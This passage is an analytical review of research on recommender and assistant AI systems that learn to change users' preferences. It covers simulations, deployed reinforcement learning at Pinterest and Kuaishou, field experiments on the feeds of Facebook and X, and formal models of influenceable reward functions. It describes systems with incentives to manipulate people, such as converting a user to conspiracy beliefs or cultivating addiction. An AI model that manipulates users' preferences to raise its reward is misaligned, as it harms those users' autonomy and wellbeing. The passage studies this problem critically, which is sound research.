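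These figures were calculated using exact knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalized one still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model was less reliable for measuring harm. It estimated the sum for the unpenalized long-horizon system in the table at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. It also estimated that this system scored 2.05 by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized system higher, but a company relying on it would have underestimated how much the other system had changed users' preferences.

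Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that real settings may not share this property. The simulation shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find such an incentive when it is strong enough, but not how strong the incentive is on any real platform.

### Random recommendations as a standard

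The comparison with random recommendations is also problematic, because a random feed reflects whatever is in the catalogue. Carroll and colleagues spread their content evenly around the circle, but if 40% of a platform's videos were celebrity gossip, a random feed would be 40% gossip too. The tastes people acquired from it would be no more natural than those acquired from any other feed.

Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but the execution lacking, because the penalty ignores whether users welcome a change. Suppose a man wants to learn to enjoy classical music, and a recommender helps by starting with film scores and working up to symphonies. He would probably not have acquired the taste from random songs, so the penalty would count the change against the recommender. Ashton and Franklin warn that denying people changes they want could trap them in preferences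 they would rather lose. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and the method will sometimes flag harmless recommenders. The comparison seems useful as a warning that someone should look more closely, but using it as a training objective would discourage good changes along with bad ones.

### Long-horizon training in real feeds

Many commercial rankings still rely mainly on predictions of immediate engagement, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025). *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) reports that Instagram Feed is one of them. Feed's prediction that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often she has liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects her habits rather than the post.

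YouTube put a reinforcement-learning policy into its recommender. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the cleanest public case of its kind. The policy chose from about a million videos, and YouTube judged it by how long people spent watching, but it ran only part of the recommender. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes another use at YouTube, in which predictions of a user's reactions feed a policy that decides, for example, whether to send a notification.

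The clearest comparison of a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one is *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which tested both on 40 million users of a Pinterest video feed. With the long-horizon system, which used reinforcement learning, people watched 8.85% more videos, saved 3.69% more, and watched 15.81% more for at least ten seconds. These gains are large for a mature product, and they show that planning ahead can increase engagement outside a simulation.

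But the system gave little weight to distant rewards. It multiplied a reward's value by 0.75 for each step of delay, so a save ten videos later counted for about 6% of an immediate one, and nothing counted after the user left. It also trained on simulated sessions in which the summary of the user's interests stayed fixed and only her recent videos and reactions changed. The system could therefore learn that a funny clip puts people in the mood for another, but not that a month of funny clips would change what they want.

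Other recommenders also optimize over longer horizons, usually with much smaller gains. The Chinese video company Kuaishou applied reinforcement learning to the lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a video's creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a test on 20% of users of its short-video feed raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Even the retention gain represents many people on a platform of that size. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different recommender, which uses rules to link short-term and long-term returns and doesn't yet optimize long-term value directly, though its developers intend to move in that direction.

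Optimizing directly for long-term engagement is difficult because people return days later and for many reasons, so it is hard to tell which recommendation brought them back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest instead identified behaviour within a session that predicts whether people become regular users, such as saving pins and exploring related ones, and trained its ranking to encourage that behaviour. Pinterest has adopted the approach in its home feed, search, related pins and notifications. The reported gains in overall engagement and retention are mostly well below 1%.

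One reward in this system is directly relevant to preference change. Pinterest gives extra weight in training to pins that a user engages with even though they are unlike any of her established interests. Wang and colleagues explain that keeping people on Pinterest depends partly on helping them find new uses for it. In a test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more such uses rose by 0.18%. Spotify has used a related idea in parts of its app. According to *Impatient Bandits*, Spotify's method scores a recommendation partly by how strong a listening habit it is likely to create.

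In these cases, people rather than an algorithm noticed that new interests and habits bring users back, and they wrote this into the objective. Neither case shows that anyone's preferences changed. A user who starts saving garden designs may have wanted a garden for years and only now discovered that Pinterest can help plan one. The Pinterest reward also doesn't make people's interests narrower or more extreme, since it favours variety.

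### How well Russell's claim holds up

A recommender has an incentive to change its users' preferences wherever its recommendations affect what people want and what they want affects later engagement. The simulations show how this incentive works, and the evidence on familiarity and habit makes it likely that both conditions hold to some degree on real platforms. Russell's more specific claim, that the incentive favours predictable users, is less certain. It holds in Carroll and colleagues' simulation because the researchers built it in, but a real platform might gain more from someone with six hobbies than from someone with one fixed obsession.

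Whether deployed systems can learn to gain by changing users' preferences depends on how companies train them. An algorithm that only predicts the next click has no obvious way to learn this, so Russell's description of ordinary click-maximizing systems is too strong. Session-level reinforcement learning can exploit preference changes that happen within minutes. Kuaishou's lifelong values and Spotify's habit forecasts could in principle reward slower changes too.

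Product testing can also reward lasting changes in users, even if every version of the recommender is myopic. Companies test versions on different groups of users for weeks and keep the one with the best results, much as Krueger and colleagues' outer loop copied the best learners. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues first penalized pins that people closed within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention fell among less frequent users. The engineers then shortened the threshold for those users to half a second, and the new version did better. Such testing selects for whatever brings people back, whether the recommender suits them better or has changed them. The search is slow and coarse, because engineers compare a handful of versions while reinforcement learning adjusts millions of numbers.

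None of these companies reported measuring whether the gains came from changing preferences. Pinterest could find out by giving both groups the same feed afterwards, as suggested for the bedtime campaign.

The political consequences have the least support. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, describe the evidence for these popular accounts of how recommenders affect people as mixed, and complain that almost every paper seems to define them differently. Even good evidence that feeds had made people more extreme would not establish Russell's explanation, because the algorithms could have promoted extreme posts just for the immediate clicks. The evidence would also have to show that the algorithms promoted those posts because of their effect on people's later choices.

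## Field experiments that switch feed algorithms on and off

Researchers can test whether a feed changes its users by giving similar people different feeds for a few weeks and then comparing them. They have done this on Facebook, Instagram and X, mostly to look for changes in political attitudes. The results of the two best-known experiments seem to conflict. Taking people off the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on their politics, but putting people on X's algorithmic feed made some of their opinions more conservative.

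### Three months without the algorithm

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, describes an experiment that the team ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US presidential election. The team recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group had a chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual algorithm. The researchers surveyed both groups before and after the election and had access to records of participants' activity on the platforms.

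On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content by almost half but increased content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Like-minded sources supplied 48.1% of the feed instead of 53.7%, and sources from the other side supplied 18.7% instead of 20.7%, so more of the feed came from the political middle. The amount of political content rose on both Facebook and Instagram. People also spent much less time on the two platforms, and more on TikTok and YouTube.

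The team had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, and issue polarization, the gap between the parties' views on policy. The team also expected people to know less about the campaign and participate less in it. The surveys showed no significant change in any of these.

The null result may reflect effects that cancelled out, since seeing less abuse might make people feel warmer towards their opponents, while seeing more politics and more dubious news might do the opposite. Two other experiments from the same project make this explanation less convincing, because they changed one part of the feed at a time and also found no effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third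 for some of 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports the same after a cut of about 70% in content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation.

Guess and colleagues suggest other reasons for caution. Three months may be too short to change political attitudes, especially during a presidential campaign. The participants' friends also kept their algorithmic feeds, so those friends could still share posts that the algorithm had shown them.

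### Meta's emergency changes

While the experiment was running, Meta changed the algorithm that the comparison group was using. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. They had found that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which made the algorithm seem to protect against misinformation.

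Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to track views of news articles on Facebook. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after the election. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic feed contained 59, a gap of 41%. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts that the algorithm would otherwise have shown, it would usually have shown 59/0.76, or about 78. That is still fewer than in the chronological feed, but the gap would be 22%.

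This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and because the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November, almost halfway through the experiment. They add that election misinformation may have surged at the same time, in which case the 24% is an underestimate of how much the changes removed.

The dispute is also about who controls such research. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) says Meta could reject a research question only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the project's original papers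 explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

The emergency changes are a smaller problem for the results on political attitudes than for those on misinformation. Removing 70% of untrustworthy content did not change people's attitudes, so a 24% drop in similar content is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. But the changes were also meant to slow viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. If Facebook's ordinary feed shows more angry posts than the comparison group saw, the experiment may have underestimated how much hostility the ordinary feed causes. Meta has not published the dates of most of the changes, so outsiders can't work out how much difference they made.

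### Seven weeks on X

The Meta experiment could only test what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed they are used to. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to study switching between the feeds in both directions, without needing X's cooperation.

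The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey in August or September.

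| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, moved to algorithm | Started on algorithm, stayed | Started on algorithm, moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

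Moving to the algorithmic feed raised agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. Scores on this measure rise in steps of one third, so the increase is equivalent to one person in seven moving up one step. Anti-Zelensky views rose by 7.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 13.0. Moving off the algorithmic feed did not significantly change any of the four measures.

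With so many survey questions, a few differences are likely to appear by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching to the algorithmic feed shifted this index by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile.

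Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one shifted the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction. This part of the experiment had 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 in the part that started on the chronological feed, so an effect equal and opposite to that of turning the algorithm on would have been easier to detect. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to come from a shortage of data.

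Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change in either direction, although people on the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative views on that summer's issues. The estimates for a combined measure of loyalty and hostility were within 0.005 standard deviations of zero.

### How reliable the result is

In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their actual setting, 89% were on their assigned feed. The main results compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it. Estimates for those who said they had complied were very similar.

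About 22% of participants dropped out before the end, at nearly the same rate in both assigned feeds. People assigned to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than people assigned to keep theirs (22.7% against 20.9%). That could bias the results if, for example, the people who most disliked conservative posts left. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far such selective dropout could have moved their estimates and concluded that it doesn't explain the findings.

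The effects appear to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample is too small to test differences between groups reliably. Democrats made up 46% of participants, and very few of them thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, whichever feed they used. The participants were active users, and people who open X once a month would probably change less.

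The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The difference was much larger for news organizations, which supplied 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. People's opinions might therefore have shifted because they saw less news, rather than because they saw more conservative posts, although people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one saw more news and their opinions stayed the same.

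X's algorithm could have this effect without being designed to favour conservatives. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that it promotes whatever gets the most engagement, and that the most engaging political posts in this setting happened to be conservative. If he is right, the same kind of algorithm could push opinion to the left in another country. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects may depend on what the platform's owner wants.

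### Following new accounts and keeping them

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. Suppose Ann has always used the chronological feed, and 15 of every 100 posts in it are conservative. When the experiment moves her to the algorithmic feed, she sees posts from accounts she doesn't follow, including some conservative activists, and she follows a few of them. If she later returns to the chronological feed, those activists will still be in it, and 24 of every 100 posts may now be conservative. Ben has used the algorithmic feed for years and followed similar activists long ago. When the experiment moves him to the chronological feed, he keeps reading their posts, so he has little reason to change his opinions.

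The data support the first part of this story. Among participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, those who moved to the algorithm followed a larger number of conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. They did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts. If they had switched back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than for people who had never left it. Leaving the algorithm did not significantly change what kinds of accounts people followed.

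This could reconcile the experiment with Meta's. Most Facebook and Instagram users were in Ben's position, because they had been using algorithmic feeds for years. If those feeds had already shaped whom they followed and what they thought, three months without the algorithm would not undo that. The null result would then mean that the effects had lasted, not that there were none.

The survey answers on X fit this account well. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. For example, 40.9% of the newcomers and 41.0% of the established users held anti-Zelensky views. If the algorithm caused the whole difference, its effect must level off within seven weeks.

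The match could also be a coincidence, because people had chosen their own starting feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed had made an effort to select it. They were slightly older, more often white, and more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that the groups could still differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. Someone who picks a chronological feed because she likes to decide what she reads may react strongly when strangers' posts suddenly appear in it. In that case, the experiment compares how two kinds of people react and gives little evidence about whether the algorithm's effects last.

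The experiment also had no group that started on the chronological feed, spent seven weeks on the algorithm and then went back. The claim that the effects persist therefore comes from comparing Ann with Ben, but tracking Ann for longer would be better. A further experiment could switch a random half of those new to the algorithm back to the chronological feed and, with their consent, remove the newly followed accounts for some of them. If opinions moved back only in the people who had those accounts removed, there would be a much stronger case that the accounts make the effects persist.

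Even then, this explanation might not apply to Facebook. It requires that Facebook's algorithm once led people to follow persuasive political accounts, which the 2020 experiment did not test. Politics is a larger part of X than of Facebook, where political news is a small fraction of what people see, so Facebook's algorithm may have had less political influence to begin with.

### Moving only the hostile posts

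Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of post in X's algorithmic feed, again without the company's cooperation. Their browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded, and a language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

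The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days, then spent the next seven moving hostile posts far down the feed for one random group and adding more of them to the feed of another. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated how they felt about the other party on a scale from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

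| Difference from comparison group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to such posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The two changes had opposite effects, as expected if hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. Most participants didn't notice any change in their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The size of the effect is less certain, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for moving posts down. Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts had no more effect than increasing their number by about a quarter, though with intervals this wide the true effects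 could be quite different.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift to about three years of change in how American partisans feel about each other. The comparison helps readers picture a two-degree shift, but makes it sound more lasting than the evidence shows. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, and the researchers don't know whether the shift lasted through the following week. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were using the feed but not in the final survey. Participants also had to use X in a desktop browser and have at least 5% political content in their feeds, which ruled out about a quarter of the people screened.

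These results are compatible with the null results for hostility in the other two experiments, because a chronological feed still contains hostile posts. On X, it includes posts from any angry people the user follows, and on Facebook it contained less abuse but more politics. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Quattrociocchi argues that changing which side people hear from often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. The Meta project's cut in like-minded content fits that pattern, although it also reduced uncivil language without making people less hostile.

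The experiment found no significant change in how much people used X, but it could not have detected small changes that matter to a company. People who saw extra hostile posts opened X an average of 1.53 times a day, compared with 1.65 in their comparison group. A real drop of 7% would alarm any platform, but in a sample of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Paying people to leave

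Other researchers have had people leave the platform entirely instead of changing their feeds. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), another part of the Meta project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 for staying away for one week, so that everyone experienced leaving.

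Leaving either platform lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. The effect on issue polarization was also close to zero. People who left Facebook knew less about recent news but may have believed fewer false stories. They also reported slightly fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

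An earlier experiment found that leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 team suggest that a presidential campaign may have exposed people to so much politics that leaving one app made little difference. They may also have asked about issues on which opinions were harder to shift.

Gauthier and colleagues think these studies support their explanation. Deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow, whereas switching off the algorithm does not, so deactivation should have larger political effects. The 2018 result fits this prediction. The much larger 2020 experiment gives it little support, since its clearest effects were on news knowledge and online political activity, such as posting and signing petitions.

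### How ranking changes what people post

All these experiments change what some users see while everyone else carries on as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that they miss a second effect of ranking, which is that people who post learn which messages spread furthest and so gradually change what is available for anyone to read.

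Suppose a columnist on X notices that her angry posts reach ten times as many people as her calm ones. Over a year, she goes from writing one angry post in five to three in five. Her followers on the chronological feed now see three times as many angry posts from her, even though no algorithm chooses their posts. An experiment that compares them with her followers on the algorithmic feed would measure only the extra angry posts the algorithm selects. It would miss the change in her writing, because that change reached both groups.

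If ranking had made the posts in both feeds equally angry, the comparison could therefore find no difference between them. Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the Meta experiment. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and suggests that the largest effect of social media, by far, is the feedback that audiences give to people who post.

If they are right, even a perfectly run experiment on individual users could not show what would happen if a platform abandoned ranking altogether. But Clementson's article is a commentary, and the size of this effect is still unknown. Its direction is also unclear, because a chronological feed rewards people for posting often, so dropping ranking might lead to less fury but many more trivial posts. A platform could measure the effect by changing the feed for everyone in some regions and not in others, then comparing what people in each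 region write. It could also give a randomly chosen half of writers an audience that doesn't depend on engagement.

### Attitudes, follows and preferences

The main outcomes in these experiments are attitudes, beliefs and the accounts people follow, rather than preferences. For example, warmth towards Republicans is an attitude, and whether the investigations into Trump were contrary to the rule of law is largely a question of belief. The researchers also did not test whether changing people's opinions made those people more valuable to the platform, as Russell's claim would require.

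The ranking of policy areas in the X experiment comes closest to measuring a preference. If a woman moves crime above healthcare after seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, she may now want different things from the government. Or she may want the same things as before but think crime is rising because she has read so many posts about robberies. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

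People choose which accounts to follow, so their choices reveal something about what they want to read. But the algorithm also introduces them to accounts they didn't know about. Someone who follows a conservative activist in August might have followed him in June if she had known he existed. Researchers could test this by showing the same activists' profiles to the people who stayed on the chronological feed, at the end of the experiment. If these people followed the activists as readily as those switched to the algorithm had, the algorithm would have helped people discover accounts they already had a taste for. If they were much less interested, weeks of exposure would probably have changed what the people switched to the algorithm wanted to read.

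The experiment on X also gave conflicting evidence about which feed people prefer. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. Yet when the researchers moved some of them to the algorithm, their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations compared with those who stayed, which suggests that they preferred the algorithm. They were no more satisfied with their lives on one feed than on the other. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a considered self may have picked the chronological feed to keep an impulsive self away from the algorithm. But some people may have picked the chronological feed years earlier, when the algorithm was worse, and found that they now liked the algorithm.

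Deactivation changed people's behaviour even after the payments ended. From the election until the end of December, people who had left Facebook for six weeks spent 23% less time on it than the comparison group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15% less time there. They may have lost the habit or come to want the apps less. They may also have learned something, since people who left Facebook came to trust political information from it slightly less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away may have made them more aware of how much poor information they had been seeing.

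## Whose preferences count when an AI system can change them

An experiment can show that a feed changed what people want, but even a perfect one can't show whether the change was good for them. Researchers paid people to take a break from Facebook before the 2020 US election, and those people spent less time on it afterwards. A company that wanted to serve them would have to decide whether to go by what they wanted before the break or after it.

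*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this choice mathematically. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

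### A reward function that can change

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead use a reward function for each possible state of mind, and the system's actions can change which state the person is in. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer.

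| Symbol | Meaning | In Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible situations | Only one |
| Θ | The person's possible cognitive states | Ordinary Bob and converted Bob |
| A | The system's possible actions | Show conspiracy content, or do nothing |
| T | How situations and cognitive states change | Conspiracy content converts him, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self |
| R_θ | How a person in cognitive state θ rates each step | See the next table |

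If the system takes action a in situation s while the person is in cognitive state θ, then T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the next situation is s′ and the next cognitive state θ′. The person's rating of that step is R_θ(s, a, s′). The θ in the rating can differ from the person's cognitive state during the step. For example, ordinary Bob wants the system to show him no conspiracies even if he becomes a believer.

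A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so Bob's conversion may change what he believes rather than what he wants. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should not generally count as a change of reward function, but they doubt that methods of learning from human feedback can distinguish the two.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
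|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's rating | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob's rating | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, based on his state of mind at the time. The first piece of conspiracy content adds −100 to the total because ordinary Bob rates it, and each later piece adds 100 because converted Bob does.

| Steps | Always show conspiracy content | Always do nothing |
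|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 |

Converting Bob pays from a horizon of three steps. (One table in the paper classes it as optimal at every horizon, but that contradicts both these numbers and the main text.)

The totals change if the same Bob rates all five steps. Ordinary Bob's ratings give conspiracy content −500 and doing nothing 50, while converted Bob's give them 500 and −500. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, which is true here. Someone then has to choose whose ratings count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose.

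### Letting the changed person judge

The rule in the table above is the real-time objective. It is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow this rule, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

A defender of this objective could say that if Bob's numbers are right, the system ought to convert him, because ordinary Bob would have rated conversion far below −100 if he dreaded it. But if ordinary Bob can lower his rating to stop the conversion, converted Bob can raise his own to make the system favour it again, and neither has a reason to stop. The defence also depends on a point from one Bob being worth the same as a point from the other.

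Carroll and colleagues have a second example that I find more damaging, because the person prefers the same action before and after being influenced. In her ordinary state, a woman rates the system doing nothing at 5 and influencing her at 0. Influence puts her in a state where she rates everything 20 points higher, so doing nothing is worth 25 and influence 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 under the real-time objective, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective therefore rewards the system for influencing her to give higher ratings, even though she prefers that it do nothing in both states.

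The final objective rates the whole sequence by the preferences the person has at the end, on the idea that people judge better in hindsight. But a system can then raise its score by changing those preferences. Even with a single step, showing Bob conspiracy content scores 100, because he has become a believer by the time he rates it.

### Letting the original person judge

If the problem is that people approve of changes to their preferences once they have changed, a system could instead optimize for what they wanted at the start. This is called the initial objective, and it seems to give the system no incentive to change anyone's preferences. Developers approximate this objective when they learn a reward model from a person once and then train a system to maximize that reward over long conversations.

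One weakness of serving people's initial preferences is that it can lock those preferences in. Suppose Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he lapses. Asking him again every month may not help, because a believer will ask for the same thing each time.

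The initial objective can also change people, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

An assistant that serves Derek's initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him forever. Suppose Derek, while still ambitious, values each year as a poet at 10. In the paper, once he is a poet, he rates each step of that life at −10. After 20 such years, the total is 200 by his initial wishes but −200 by the wishes he has as a poet. The change in his wishes doesn't itself raise the assistant's score, but the assistant can't fulfil his ambition without causing it. Carroll and colleagues count this as an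 influence incentive, because their definition covers any case in which every best policy changes the person's reward function from what it would have been without the system, even as a side effect.

Parfit discussed two theories that bear on what Derek should do. According to the present-aim theory, a person should act on what he wants now, without giving special weight to what he will want later. According to the self-interest theory, he should do what will be best for him in the long run, even if it conflicts with what he wants now. The initial objective is close to the first theory. The second seems kinder to Derek, but it requires somebody's standard for what is best for him. Carroll and colleagues report that Parfit, in an earlier essay, doubted that anyone could assess a life from no particular point in time, because every evaluation comes from some moment within it. An assistant can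 plan across Derek's whole life without living through any of it, but the ratings it needs for planning all come from Derek at particular times.

The natural-shift objective is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences a person would have had at each step without the system. The penalty in the simulation of users on a circle was of this kind, and used random recommendations to represent natural change. The objective protects ordinary Bob, who would have stayed ordinary, but not Derek. Without the assistant, Derek would have remained an ambitious man who never wrote a poem, and that man's ratings favour the push. A system with this objective also wouldn't aim to help people develop in ways they couldn't have managed alone.

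Finally, developers could use the privileged objective, which means choosing one reward function as the correct one and serving only that. Models that are designed to infer what people want apart from their temptations do something similar. The results will be good if the developers choose well, but the objective doesn't help them choose. If they choose Derek's ambition, the outcome can be the same as under the initial objective.

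### How far ahead the system looks

The myopic objective uses the person's current ratings but considers only the next step. Such a system would leave ordinary Bob alone, because conspiracy content scores −100 immediately and the system ignores the later gains. Although a short horizon looks safe in this example, Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon matters in three ways, not all of which favour a short one.

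A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten conversations to weaken someone's belief, training that only counts rewards from the next three can't teach a system to do it. A longer horizon also allows more time for the gains from influence to outweigh an initial loss in reward, as in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this second effect for cases with two reward functions, no chance events and a permanent change. If the average real-time reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence becomes optimal at some long enough horizon.

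But a longer horizon can also reveal harms that don't appear over a short one. Suppose a reader who trusts a news feed gets 12 points from a clickbait headline and 10 from an ordinary story. Clickbait disappoints her, so she gets only 3 points from whatever she sees next.

| | Next item | Item after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait, then news | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| News, then news | 10 | 10 | 20 |
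| News, then clickbait | 10 | 12 | 22 |

A myopic system shows the user clickbait, while one that looks two steps ahead starts with news and plans to show clickbait afterwards. If it makes a new two-step plan after every item, it keeps putting the clickbait off and never shows it. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

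They warn that lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might make it worthwhile for the system to build up an addiction instead. A given kind of influence also doesn't always become more attractive as the horizon grows. In one case they construct, leaving a person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing her loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, like a craze that wears off. The influence is worthwhile for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones, so an engineer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss it.

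It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube picked one video at a time without planning a sequence, but it chose each by predicting how long the whole session would last, which depends on the videos that come later. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a predictor on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it moves towards the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. Real predictions are imperfect and audiences change, so nobody knows how closely real systems approach that policy. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a company avoids long-term influence just by not using reinforcement learning.

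### Changing people only when all their selves agree

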